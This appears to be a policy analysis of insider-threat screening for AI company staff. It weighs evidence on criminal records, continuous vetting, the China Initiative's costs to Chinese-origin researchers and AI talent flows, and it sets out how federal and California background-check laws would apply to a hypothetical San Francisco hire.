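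Carnegie Mellon University's collection of insider cases is larger, with about 1,100 malicious insiders, and covers more kinds of crime. No outsider is known to have prompted about six in seven of them. Motives also vary with the crime. Security Magazine reports that revenge was the most frequent motive in insider attacks on critical infrastructure, usually after a bad experience at work, in contrast to what researchers had found in banking and finance. A company that looked for only one motive, such as greed, might therefore miss employees with another, such as a vengeful employee who wants to wreck a training run.

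### Criminal records and conduct at work

A search for criminal convictions is one of the most common background checks. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2016), in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, compared people with and without a criminal past among 1.3 million who enlisted in the US military between 2002 and 2009. Those with a criminal past were no more likely than the others to be discharged for misconduct or poor performance, and the army promoted them slightly faster and to higher ranks.

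The military reviewed each applicant with a record as a "whole person" and admitted only those it thought had changed. The result therefore shows that careful selection can work, but not that a record never matters. The researchers called for others to test whether the same approach would succeed with civilian employers, according to UMass Amherst, where two of them worked.

Results from civilian call centres were more mixed. In BioMed Central's *Criminal background and job performance*, Weiss, a researcher at Northwestern University, and two co-authors found that workers with criminal records stayed much longer and were less likely to resign than their colleagues. They were 34% more likely to commit misconduct in sales jobs, but not in customer service jobs. Misconduct covered everything from frequent absence to crime, and the researchers wrote that most of the cost to employers probably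 came from absence and petty theft. They suggested that a salesperson with a record could still be a good investment, because replacing staff who leave is expensive.

Neither study measured spying, and a record of burglary or drug possession has no obvious connection with selling secrets to a foreign state. Of the 83 people Jaros and colleagues studied, 25 matched the clearance guideline on criminal conduct, so a criminal records search would have found nothing on at least 58. A conviction for fraud or theft of trade secrets would be more relevant to a job with access to model weights, but few applicants for such jobs are likely to have one. A records search therefore protects an AI company mainly against ordinary dishonesty.

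### Continuous vetting and automatic alerts

US agencies used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. Of the 209 people in Herbig's collection, 56 spied for five years or more, long enough to face at least one five-yearly review if they held a clearance. The government has largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers continually check official records and send an alert when something changes. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. The council, which oversees the reform, rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

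Following up on alerts is already a strain. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. Those 27,000 cases equal less than 1% of the number of people enrolled. The invented company's check, which flags about one person in ten, would have produced more than 400,000 cases in the same population.

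Some vetting alerts take a long time to resolve. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026), a manager at the defence contractor MANTECH complains that unresolved alerts have delayed employees who were moving to new positions. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reports that some people with open cases are still working in trusted posts, and that employers have no reliable timetable for a decision. These delays can make a wrongly flagged employee lose a move she deserved, or let a dangerous one keep her access for months. An AI company that used alerts to restrict access would have the same problem unless it hired enough investigators to settle each case quickly.

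The council separates alerts that told officials something new from those about matters the person or someone else had already reported. This shows whether the system adds information, but a new fact may still be harmless. The published figures do not include the share of alerts that turned out to be false or the number of spies the system missed. Even basic counts are unreliable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked what seven agencies reported about their programmes for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and classed 86% of their continuous vetting data as inaccurate or incomplete. This does not mean that 86% of alerts were wrong.

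Software that monitors how staff use computers can produce many false alarms because it judges every employee again each day. Suppose a program wrongly flags only one innocent employee in 1,000 each day. At a company of 5,000, it would produce five false alarms daily, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. If there were a handful of real thefts that year, an investigator would have to check hundreds of harmless downloads to find each one. Linwei Ding's uploads sat in Google's logs for months, and a program that sent too many alerts could have hidden them just as well as one that sent none. Vendors that quote an error rate should say whether it applies to each person, each day or each file.

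An alert about unusual copying of model files has an advantage over a flag based on a person's background. The copying is close to the harm itself, and an investigator can usually check it by asking what the files were for. An employee flagged for having a relative in Shanghai is harder to clear, because she cannot prove that nobody will ever pressure her.

### Checks without error rates

Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security rest on limited evidence. One example is the questionnaire on foreign contacts that Thiergart and colleagues recommend for AI companies. The studies described above give no figures for how many spies such a form would expose at a private firm, how many loyal employees it would flag, or how many people would lie on it. None of them compared AI companies that screen heavily with those that screen lightly. In 2003, the National Research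 Council looked for research on combining several screening methods and found good theoretical reasons to expect an improvement but no serious investigations. The 6% figure for a second check therefore comes from a calculation rather than a study.

It is hard to measure what share of spies a check catches because there are so few to test it on. If a company knew of five spies and its check had flagged four, the natural estimate would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Testers who pose as insiders, as Delaney and colleagues propose, could supply more cases, though a tester who risks nothing may behave differently from a frightened employee with a handler.

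The rate of false flags is much easier to measure than the share of spies caught, since nearly everyone on the staff is innocent. A company could run a new questionnaire for a year without acting on the answers, count how many people it flags, and have investigators look into a sample of them. If the questionnaire flagged 2,000 of 5,000 employees, the company would know it was nearly useless before it harmed anyone's career. No AI company has published such a trial.

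## Surveys and counts of what suspicion costs

When a company wrongly suspects an employee, that person may resign, and so may colleagues who think they will be next. Most measurements of this effect come from American universities during the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to stop people stealing trade secrets or spying for the Chinese government.

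### The China Initiative's cases

Prosecutors charged 148 people under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), given to a House committee by the head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, reports that almost 90% of the defendants in the department's press releases were of Asian descent. In 2020 a senior official told all 94 of the department's districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft. Yang objects that there was no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in every district. The instruction would tempt prosecutors to charge whatever they could find.

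In 2021, MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the programme's cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft of trade secrets as well as spying. Yang describes the vast majority as paperwork cases, in which scientists had not told a university or funding agency about ties to China. That description is probably too broad, because hacking and breaches of export law also fall outside the Act.

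The programme led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Two of the convictions and guilty pleas that prosecutors won against academics involved theft of trade secrets and none involved espionage, ASEE Prism (2022) reported. A false statement can still hide something serious. A professor at the Air War College, which trains US military officers, admitted lying about his relationship with a Chinese official who was seeking sensitive information.

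Several of the best-known prosecutions failed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, of hiding Chinese ties in grant applications, and a court dismissed all the charges in January 2022. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the judge threw out his fraud convictions that September. An appeals court later overturned his remaining conviction, for a false statement, after a five-year legal fight (Chemistry World, *Chinese-born chemist cleared of last conviction under US's espionage probe*). Two other academics had milder outcomes in the week Tao was acquitted of fraud, but neither escaped punishment entirely, according to Thomas (2022), *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down*.

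The pattern predates the programme. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, Kim (2018) sorted defendants under the Economic Espionage Act by surname and found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of them from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. That rise could reflect more theft linked to China, more attention from prosecutors, or both. The outcomes of the cases are better evidence of bias. Kim's 2021 update, summarised in SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, covers 384 people. Yang reports from it that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as likely to be falsely accused, which Kim inferred from outcomes such as acquittals and dropped charges. Some of those defendants may have been guilty, but that would not explain why cases against one group failed so much more often, unless the evidence against that group was harder to use in court.

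Companies that train staff to report suspicious behaviour face a trade-off, because tips from colleagues catch many real spies but can also put an employee through years of legal trouble over an ordinary email. In an earlier case, Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, emailed public information to a former classmate in China and put him in touch with a colleague who could tell him more. The colleague reported her. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 and later dropped the case, but her employer still moved to dismiss her. In 2018 a federal board ruled that she should have her job back.

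The programme could still return. A 2026 spending bill contained language that would have prompted the department to revive it, but Congress removed that language in January, according to *Community Victory* (2026), a statement by AASF, a scholars' group that had campaigned against it.

### What Chinese-origin scientists told researchers

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the most cited survey of the programme's effects, received 1,304 replies from scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, including 21% who were unsure. SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

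Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire, so the survey has no response rate. People who are worried about an issue are often keener to answer questions about it. If scientists who had considered leaving were twice as likely to reply as the rest, 61% of respondents would correspond to 44% of everyone who saw the questionnaire. If they were three times as likely, it would correspond to 34%. The survey could also understate fear, because scientists who fear the government may not want to say so in writing. Xie and colleagues warn of such biases. The survey is good evidence that fear was common, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

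Xie and colleagues also tracked the addresses that scientists gave on more than 2.3 million papers. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. These figures reflect actual moves, but they can't isolate the cause, because the pandemic and a rapid expansion of Chinese science happened in the same years. The method also can't follow anyone who joins a company that does not publish. Most China-born scientists in the United States still intended to stay.

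Scrutiny also affected the work of people who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties. Their life-science output and the overall influence of their papers fell after the investigations began. Most of the 12 scientists the researchers interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had lost their funding for several years.

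### How much American AI research depends on people from abroad

The counts below measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared across rows. The earliest comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and is based on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The government's figure comes from the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Two of the counts are by The Economist and appeared in Spanish in La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. The estimate of about 70% comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

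| Group | Year | Method | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS | 2019 | Country of first degree, in a sample of 675 authors worldwide | 27% China, 31% United States | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| Leading AI researchers in the United States | 2023 | Born or educated abroad | About 70% | Just Security |
| New PhDs in AI-related fields | Published 2025 | Citizenship | Nearly half not US citizens | White House |
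| Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS | 2025 | Country of first degree, in a random sample of 600 papers | About 35% China, the same for the United States | La Nación |
| 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2025 | Any degree from a Chinese institution | 15% | La Nación |

The country of a researcher's first degree is a rough guide to origin. By that measure, a woman who moved from Shanghai to Ohio at ten counts as American, and an American who studied in Beijing counts as Chinese. The GPT-5 figure is the only one for a single company's product, and it is low partly because the list includes marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China.

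It is less clear whether this dependence is growing. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the share of top researchers in the United States with Chinese degrees at 38% in 2022, so The Economist's 35% would be a slight fall. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a larger study led by Damien Ma, found that the share had risen by four percentage points. Either way, an American AI company that became unattractive to Chinese-educated researchers would lose access to about a third of the top researchers in the United States.

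### Who has left, and who no longer comes

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. About 2.3% left each year, over a period that included almost all of the China Initiative. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a PhD stayed long term, so the fears in the survey did not lead to a mass departure from this group. With only 100 people, the true share who left could plausibly be from 7% to 21%.

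A few departures can still matter a lot. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now use.

Departures seem to have sped up since. Recruitment firms counted more than 30 senior AI researchers who moved from the United States to China in the twelve months to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). They included Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. The researchers cited high pay, the chance to see their work used quickly, and strict US immigration rules. Recruiters profit from such moves and have some reason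 to exaggerate them, and 30 people is few beside the thousands who stayed. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey.

The change is clearer among people who might once have come to the United States. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as tensions rose. They compared the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, to remove the effect of events that hit both equally. Ma's study of 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025 found a similar shift. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 57% worked in China in 2022 and 69% did by the 2025 conference, according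 to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Ma attributes this to better opportunities at home as well as barriers to entering the United States. DeepSeek is an example of how good those opportunities have become. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of 271 of its researchers and found that 53.5% had only ever worked at Chinese institutions.

All these counts end before June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two of its models for over two weeks. The order revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign staff, but nobody has yet measured whether it made anyone leave.

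### The case for suspicion

Security specialists argue that the danger justifies some of this harm. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, writes that under a 2017 Chinese intelligence law, citizens face prison if they refuse government requests. He adds that Chinese talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, plus housing, laboratory space and shares. An American company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from one of these programmes.

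Lyons also addresses the collapsed prosecutions. He estimates that US prosecutors bring 10 to 20 cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, compared with thousands of incidents, because companies keep quiet to protect their share price or their business in China. If he is right, the China Initiative mostly looked in the wrong places, and its results are a poor measure of how much spying there is. The initiative may also have deterred some thieves, which a count of cases would not show.

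Yang accepts that Chinese economic espionage is real, and *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), in which the think tank ITIF argues for a tougher response, calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial. They disagree mainly over whom to suspect. The intelligence law applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help a company decide which of its Chinese employees to worry about. Membership of a talent programme is a much better criterion because it depends on what a particular person did, and a company can ask everyone in a sensitive job about outside pay.

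### From universities to companies

Xie and colleagues left replies from industry out of their analysis, and several of the fears they measured have little to do with company work. An engineer at OpenAI does not apply for federal grants and would rarely face charges over a university disclosure form. She might worry more about her visa, or about a security team that can read her messages. Pay matters too, since a company can offer a nervous researcher far more than a university can. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed, 41 worked for companies, so American firms evidently kept many of them through the years of the China Initiative.

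Losing a researcher is also a security problem for a company, because she takes secret methods with her, as Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers born in China. If one in 4,300 were a spy, the rate implied by Jacob Coxon's guess, the company would expect 0.23 spies among them, or about two if spies were ten times as common. If checks aimed only at this group raised its yearly resignation rate by one percentage point, ten more people would leave each year. Many would join American rivals, and what an honest person remembers does less damage than a stolen copy of the weights, but the company would bear the loss every year, even if it employed no spies.

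A company could measure this effect better than Xie and colleagues could, because it knows how many people it has asked. It could survey staff anonymously before introducing a new check and again a year later, then compare resignations in teams that faced the check with those in teams that did not.

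## Rules on background reports and criminal records

An American employer may investigate a candidate's past, but it must tell the candidate if it hires an outside firm to do so. A federal law and a California law set most of the rules for these checks. Another California law and a San Francisco ordinance govern the use of criminal records, so all four can apply to a single hire.

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco makes a woman a conditional offer on Monday 1 March 2027 for a job in which she could copy model weights. It asks an outside firm to confirm her degrees and past jobs, search court records, and look for business or government ties abroad. She has a 2015 conviction for shoplifting and a 2022 conviction for breaking into a former employer's computers.

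### The federal steps

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit checks. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681a, a consumer report includes information about a person's character, reputation or way of living that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in deciding whether to hire, promote, reassign or retain them. A consumer reporting agency is a firm that regularly gathers such information and passes it to others, usually for a fee. A search for foreign ties therefore counts as a consumer report if a company buys it from such a firm.

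Before ordering the report, the company must give the finalist a written notice and get her written permission. Section 1681b(b)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the notice to be a document that contains nothing else, though she may sign her permission on it. Courts read this strictly. In *Walker v. Fred Meyer* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states held that any extraneous information on the form breaks the rule. The company must also certify to the firm preparing the report that it has followed these steps and will not use the report to violate discrimination law.

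If a company is inclined to reject an applicant even partly because of a background report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to send her a copy and a summary of her rights before it decides (section 1681b(b)(3)), so that she can point out mistakes. The Act sets no minimum wait for her answer, and many employers allow about five business days. She can also dispute an entry with the firm that prepared the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate (section 1681i). The company need not hold the job open that long, so she could lose it even if her dispute succeeds.

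An employer that rejects an applicant because of a background report must send a final notice under section 1681m. The notice names the firm that supplied the report and, according to the privacy blog PogoWasRight, explains the applicant's right to dispute the report and to request another free copy within 60 days.

These duties can also apply to milder decisions. Federal law defines an adverse action as a refusal to hire or any other employment decision that adversely affects a current or prospective employee. If the company hired the finalist but kept her away from the weights because of the report, it would probably owe her the same copy and notices, since it would have denied her the job it offered.

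### What ICRAA adds

In federal law, the term "investigative consumer report" covers only reports based on interviews with people who know the candidate. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which dates from 1975, defines the term more broadly. Its definition, in section 1786.2 of the Civil Code, covers information about the candidate's character, reputation or way of living "obtained through any means", so it includes an ordinary court search by an outside firm.

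Section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires a separate notice, so the finalist gets two forms. The California form must give the firm's name, address and telephone number, the purpose of the report, and the nature and scope of the investigation. A company that planned to look for ties to foreign governments probably could not describe the work as a check of her degrees. The form, or a separate consent form, must also have a box she can tick to request a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the company must send her the copy within three business days of receiving the report, whether or not it hires her. If the company refuses her after getting a report, section 1786.40 requires it to tell her so and name the firm.

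ICRAA also bars the firm from reporting a conviction more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole (section 1786.18, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack). Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions. Its limits on other old items, in section 1681c, do not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would include almost any AI researcher's job. California makes no exception for high salaries. The firm can therefore report the finalist's 2022 conviction but not the one from 2015.

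The same section bars "any other adverse information" more than seven years old. If a foreign talent programme paid the finalist until 2018 and she has had no contact with it since, the firm probably could not report the payments in 2027, so the company would have to ask her about them itself. The firm must also check the accuracy of any court record within the 30 days before it delivers the report. If a former colleague tells the firm something damaging, the firm can report it only if a second source with independent, direct knowledge confirms it or the colleague is the best possible source. This rule would make it hard to report a rumour that she had promised code to a foreign official.

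The Act also covers repeat checks, because its definition of employment purposes includes promotion, reassignment and retention. If a company hired an outside firm to do the six-monthly screening that RAND recommends, each employee could ask for two reports a year.

Under section 1786.50, a company that breaks any of these rules owes the person her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus her legal costs. A court can add punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or with gross negligence. The $10,000 sum isn't available in class actions. The legislature set the fixed sum at $300 in 1975, then raised it to $2,500 in 1998 and $10,000 in 2001 because it thought the lower amounts gave firms too little reason to comply.

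*Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026), decided by the California Court of Appeal in February, made it easier to claim money for breaches of background-check rules. Tina Parsonage accepted a sales job at Wal-Mart in 2018, subject to a background check. The 14-page disclosure form listed six firms that might do the check and a number to call to find out which one had. Wal-Mart mailed her the report and hired her. In 2021 she sued, arguing that the form should have named only the firm that did the check. The trial judge agreed with Wal-Mart that she had suffered no harm, since she got the job. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that she could sue over the breach without showing that it had harmed her.

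Parsonage's report also wrongly stated that she had been convicted of driving a commercial vehicle on a suspended licence. It was an ordinary vehicle, a difference that could matter to an employer hiring drivers. The state supreme court declined in April to hear Wal-Mart's appeal, though two justices wanted to take the case, according to *A second straight no-straight-grant conference* (2026) on At the Lectern, a blog by the law firm that represented Wal-Mart. Two earlier appeal rulings had required proof of harm under a similar statute, so the question of whether plaintiffs must prove harm may return.

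Parsonage's lawyer had brought similar claims against Wal-Mart for 141 people, which at $10,000 each would come to $1.41 million before legal fees. A careless form could likewise cost a fast-growing AI company several million dollars. But the fixed sum does little to deter deliberate secret checks on a few people. For the 20 people whom RAND would allow to copy weights, it comes to $200,000, far less than the weights are worth. Punitive damages are a better deterrent, and so is the outside firm's liability, which gives the firm a reason to refuse the work.

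### Criminal records

California's Fair Chance Act, section 12952 of the Government Code, applies to employers with five or more employees. They may not ask about convictions on the application form or consider them before making a conditional offer. Even after the offer, they generally may not consider an arrest that led to no conviction, or a conviction that a court has sealed or dismissed.

After the offer, the company must judge the finalist's particular record against the particular job, considering how serious the offence was, how long ago the offence and sentence were, and what the job involves. It may refuse her only if the conviction bears directly and adversely on her duties. A conviction for drink-driving would rarely meet that test for someone who trains models. The company could probably defend refusing someone convicted of breaking into an employer's computers, because that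 is much closer to the harm it fears, but it must still consider the details. The US military judged recruits with records in much the same way, with good results.

If the company is inclined to reject the applicant, it must write to her, name the conviction, enclose any report and give her at least five business days to respond. She gets five more if she writes that the record is wrong and that she is gathering evidence. If the company then rejects her, it must tell her in writing that she has the right to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. It does not have to explain its reasoning in either letter.

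San Francisco's Fair Chance Ordinance, Article 142 of the city's Labor and Employment Code, gives her seven days to respond and bars most employers from considering convictions more than seven years old, counted from the date of sentencing. ICRAA stops an outside firm from reporting the shoplifting conviction but does not stop the company from finding it in a newspaper. The ordinance forbids the company to use the conviction, however it learns of it.

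The table shows how the four laws apply together if the company hands the finalist its notices in person and she disputes the record on the last day.

| March 2027 | What happens | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | The company makes a conditional offer and gives her two separate disclosure forms. She signs and ticks the box for a copy. | 1681b(b)(2); 1786.16; 12952 |
| Monday 8 | The report arrives, with the 2022 conviction but not the one from 2015. | 1786.18 |
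| Thursday 11 | The last day to send her copy. The company encloses its preliminary decision and the federal summary of her rights. | 1786.16(b); 1681b(b)(3); 12952 |
| Thursday 18 | Her five business days under state law and seven days under city law both end. | 12952; Article 142 |
| Thursday 25 | Her extra five business days end. | 12952 |
| Friday 26 | The earliest day on which the company can refuse her. | 12952; 1681m; 1786.40 |

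If a check turns up a conviction, the company has to keep the job open for almost four weeks. This delay matters when rivals want the same researchers, but it should be rare. The fair chance rules also have little effect on a search for foreign influence, because a tie to a foreign government is not a conviction. A company can look for such ties before it makes an offer, as long as it keeps criminal records out of the search.

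### Does ICRAA prevent foreign-influence checks?

Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that, in effect, it does, because the candidate could see the finished assessment.

A company cannot lawfully pay an outside firm for a secret report on a job finalist as part of routine hiring. If the finalist is a foreign agent, the required notice warns her that someone will look for foreign ties, and the report may reveal which ones the firm found. It would help her handlers to learn that the firm had found a link to a front company they thought was well hidden. She can have the report even if she gets the job, which would spoil a plan to hire her and watch what she does.

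ICRAA protects some of the firm's sources. The person screened can inspect the firm's file on her, but under section 1786.10 of the Civil Code the firm need not reveal a source it used only for that report, unless she sues and obtains it through the court. This exception would often cover a former colleague who agreed to talk. It does not cover public records or databases that anyone can buy, though a foreign intelligence service could search those itself. Sometimes the information itself identifies the source, because only one person could have known it.

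The law doesn't prevent an open check, which has some value. A candidate who is warned that the company will look for undeclared foreign employment may declare it, lie about it in writing or withdraw, and any of these helps the company. The warning is most useful against people with something simple to hide, such as a second salary, and least useful against a trained agent with a carefully prepared history. A secret check by a commercial firm might well miss that agent too.

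Lyons's plan to set aside state law would not be enough to keep an outside firm's assessment from a rejected agent, unless the new federal authority he wants also overrode the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If Congress set ICRAA aside and the company refused the finalist because of the firm's findings, the federal Act would still require the company to get her consent for the report and give her a copy before refusing her. The main difference would be for people the company hired, who would lose their state-law right to a copy.

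### Work the company does itself

Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies only if the employer uses a consumer reporting agency. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) mostly works the same way. It defines an agency as someone who supplies reports to third parties for money, which leaves out a company's own security staff. ICRAA's section 1786.55, as reproduced in California Code (2010), also leaves unchanged existing law on information that employers gather for background checks without such an agency.

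The company's investigators could therefore search foreign company registers, read the finalist's papers and patents, ask her to complete a questionnaire and talk to her former colleagues. She would have no right under ICRAA to a copy of their notes. The two-source rule for damaging interview information and the seven-year limit would not apply either, because both bind only outside firms. A candidate may be worse off under an in-house check than under the reports Lyons complains about.

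Court records are the main exception. Section 1786.53 of the Civil Code applies when an employer itself gathers public records for employment purposes. It defines public records as records of an arrest, indictment, conviction, civil court action, tax lien or unpaid judgment. The company must give her a copy within seven days. She can waive this right by ticking a box, but if the company takes an adverse action because of the record, it must still give her a copy. An entry in a Hong Kong company register is open to the public, but the section's definition does not cover it.

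An ordinary internet search can trigger this rule. According to the 2023 edition of Seyfarth Shaw's guide, the first appeal under ICRAA, in 2005, concerned an employer who found a court decision online that mentioned an employee's felony. The employer questioned him until he confessed, then dismissed him.

| Who gathers the information | What it is | What the candidate or employee receives |
|---|---|---|
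| Outside firm, routine check | Anything about her character, reputation or way of living | Notice, a request for consent, a copy if she asks, and a copy before any refusal based on it |
| Company's own staff | Court records, tax liens and unpaid judgments | A copy within seven days unless she waives it, and always after an adverse action |
| Company's own staff | Company registers, papers, patents, interviews | Nothing under ICRAA or the federal Act |
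| Outside firm, suspected misconduct | Evidence about the suspected conduct | No notice beforehand, and a summary after an adverse action |

A company could also buy only the facts from an outside firm and have its own security staff assess the risk. The firm might report that the finalist is a director of a business in Shenzhen, and she would see that finding. The security staff could then write a memo on whether a foreign ministry might use the business to put pressure on her. Under the definitions in section 1786.2, the memo is not a report from an agency, so ICRAA does not require the company to share it. This would be much less clear if a paid consultant wrote the memo, because the consultant might count as an agency.

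The company might not be able to keep the memo secret. If it hired her, section 1198.5 of the Labor Code would let her inspect her personnel records. California's general privacy act also lets job applicants ask large companies what information the companies hold about them. Both rights have exceptions. A court could order disclosure in a discrimination case. Writing such memos also requires trained investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring them, but a startup with thirty staff might have to choose between an open report from an outside firm and no check at all.

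### Exceptions for misconduct and national security

Both laws relax their rules once an employer suspects someone of misconduct. ICRAA's requirements on notice, consent and copies do not apply to a report that an employer orders because it suspects the person of wrongdoing (section 1786.16(c)). Section 1681a(y) of federal law makes a similar exception for investigations into suspected misconduct at work, or into compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. After an adverse action, the employer must give the person a summary of the findings but need not name sources it used only for that investigation.

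Under these exceptions, an outside firm could have investigated in secret for Google in December 2023, when it caught Linwei Ding uploading files, and for OpenAI when its staff found a recorder behind a television. The finalist's case is different because nobody suspects her of anything. Having a brother in a foreign army is not misconduct, and a company that treated it as suspicious to avoid the notice would take a serious legal risk. The federal wording on written policies is broader, but it fits employees much better than applicants. A company could investigate whether someone had broken a rule that staff must declare outside jobs, as long as the rule already existed.

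The exception in California law is also narrow, because it removes the duties in section 1786.16 but not the limits on old records or the right to inspect the investigating firm's file. An employee who guessed which firm was investigating her could ask to see its file.

Federal law has a separate exception for national security, in section 1681b(b)(4), but only US government agencies can use it. The head of the agency, or a senior security official acting for the head, must find in writing that giving the person a copy of the report in the normal way would cause a serious harm listed in the law, such as flight from prosecution, the destruction of evidence or the exposure of classified information. The agency can then act against the person without first providing the report. When the investigation ends, the agency must give the person a copy, with any classified parts removed, and explain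 what the investigation was about.

The exception covers only inquiries into whether someone may see classified information, or whether such information has been lost or compromised. An AI company can't use it, and neither could a government agency that bought a background report on an engineer who worked only on commercial model weights. If officials searched their own intelligence files, as under the June 2026 memorandum on helping companies with vetting, they would not need to buy a report, so the exception would matter much less.

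### Proposals for federal preemption

Lyons asks Congress to preempt (override) the state law ICRAA and to give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Those terms usually apply to companies that want to handle classified work. He also wants compulsory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which would include many universities.

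Lyons does not limit his proposal to particular types of jobs. ICRAA also protects tenants and people buying insurance, so overriding the whole statute would remove protections unrelated to espionage. He writes that new laws should target the Chinese state and not Chinese people, but his proposal on state law contains no rule about whom a company could check or how it could use the result.

Just Security suggests a narrower version, in which Congress would override only the procedural rules of ICRAA and similar laws, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This fits the strongest part of Lyons's case, since secrecy matters most for the few people who could move model weights. The effect would depend on how the law defined those roles, because a company that keeps all its code in one shared repository could argue that most of its engineers hold them. Neither Lyons nor Just Security points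 to a bill that would make either change.

Part of ICRAA may be open to challenge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the Fair Credit Reporting Act, concludes in *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that the Act displaces state law across broad areas of credit reporting. This interpretation replaced one from 2022 that had left states much more room. The Bureau acknowledges that its interpretation is not binding and that courts decide these questions, so a company that relied on it would risk a judge reading the statute differently.

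The statute lists eleven subjects on which states may not add rules. One is the duties of anyone who takes an adverse action, so the statute may override ICRAA's requirement of notice after a refusal. Another is the content of reports, with an exception for state laws in force on 30 September 1996. That exception probably protects much of ICRAA's long-standing limit on reporting old records, but not its newer ban on reporting medical debt.

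ICRAA's rules on notice, consent and copies, the ones Lyons objects to, look safer from being overridden by federal law. The federal rules on those matters are in section 1681b(b). The list of eleven subjects includes subsections (c) and (e) of that section but not (b), which suggests that Congress left (b) out deliberately. In *Parsonage*, the court enforced the notice rule three months after the Bureau's interpretation appeared, but Wal-Mart had sought judgment only on harm, so the ruling does not settle whether federal law overrides the rule.

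The main objection to a secret report is that its subject cannot correct it. The California legislature wanted people to receive their reports partly because identity theft can go unnoticed for years. If a North Korean worker has used an honest programmer's name, her report might list jobs she never held. A search for foreign ties could mix people up even more often, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. A finalist wrongly listed as a director of a company in Shenzhen would recognize the mistake immediately, but the firm might never learn of it if she didn't see the report.

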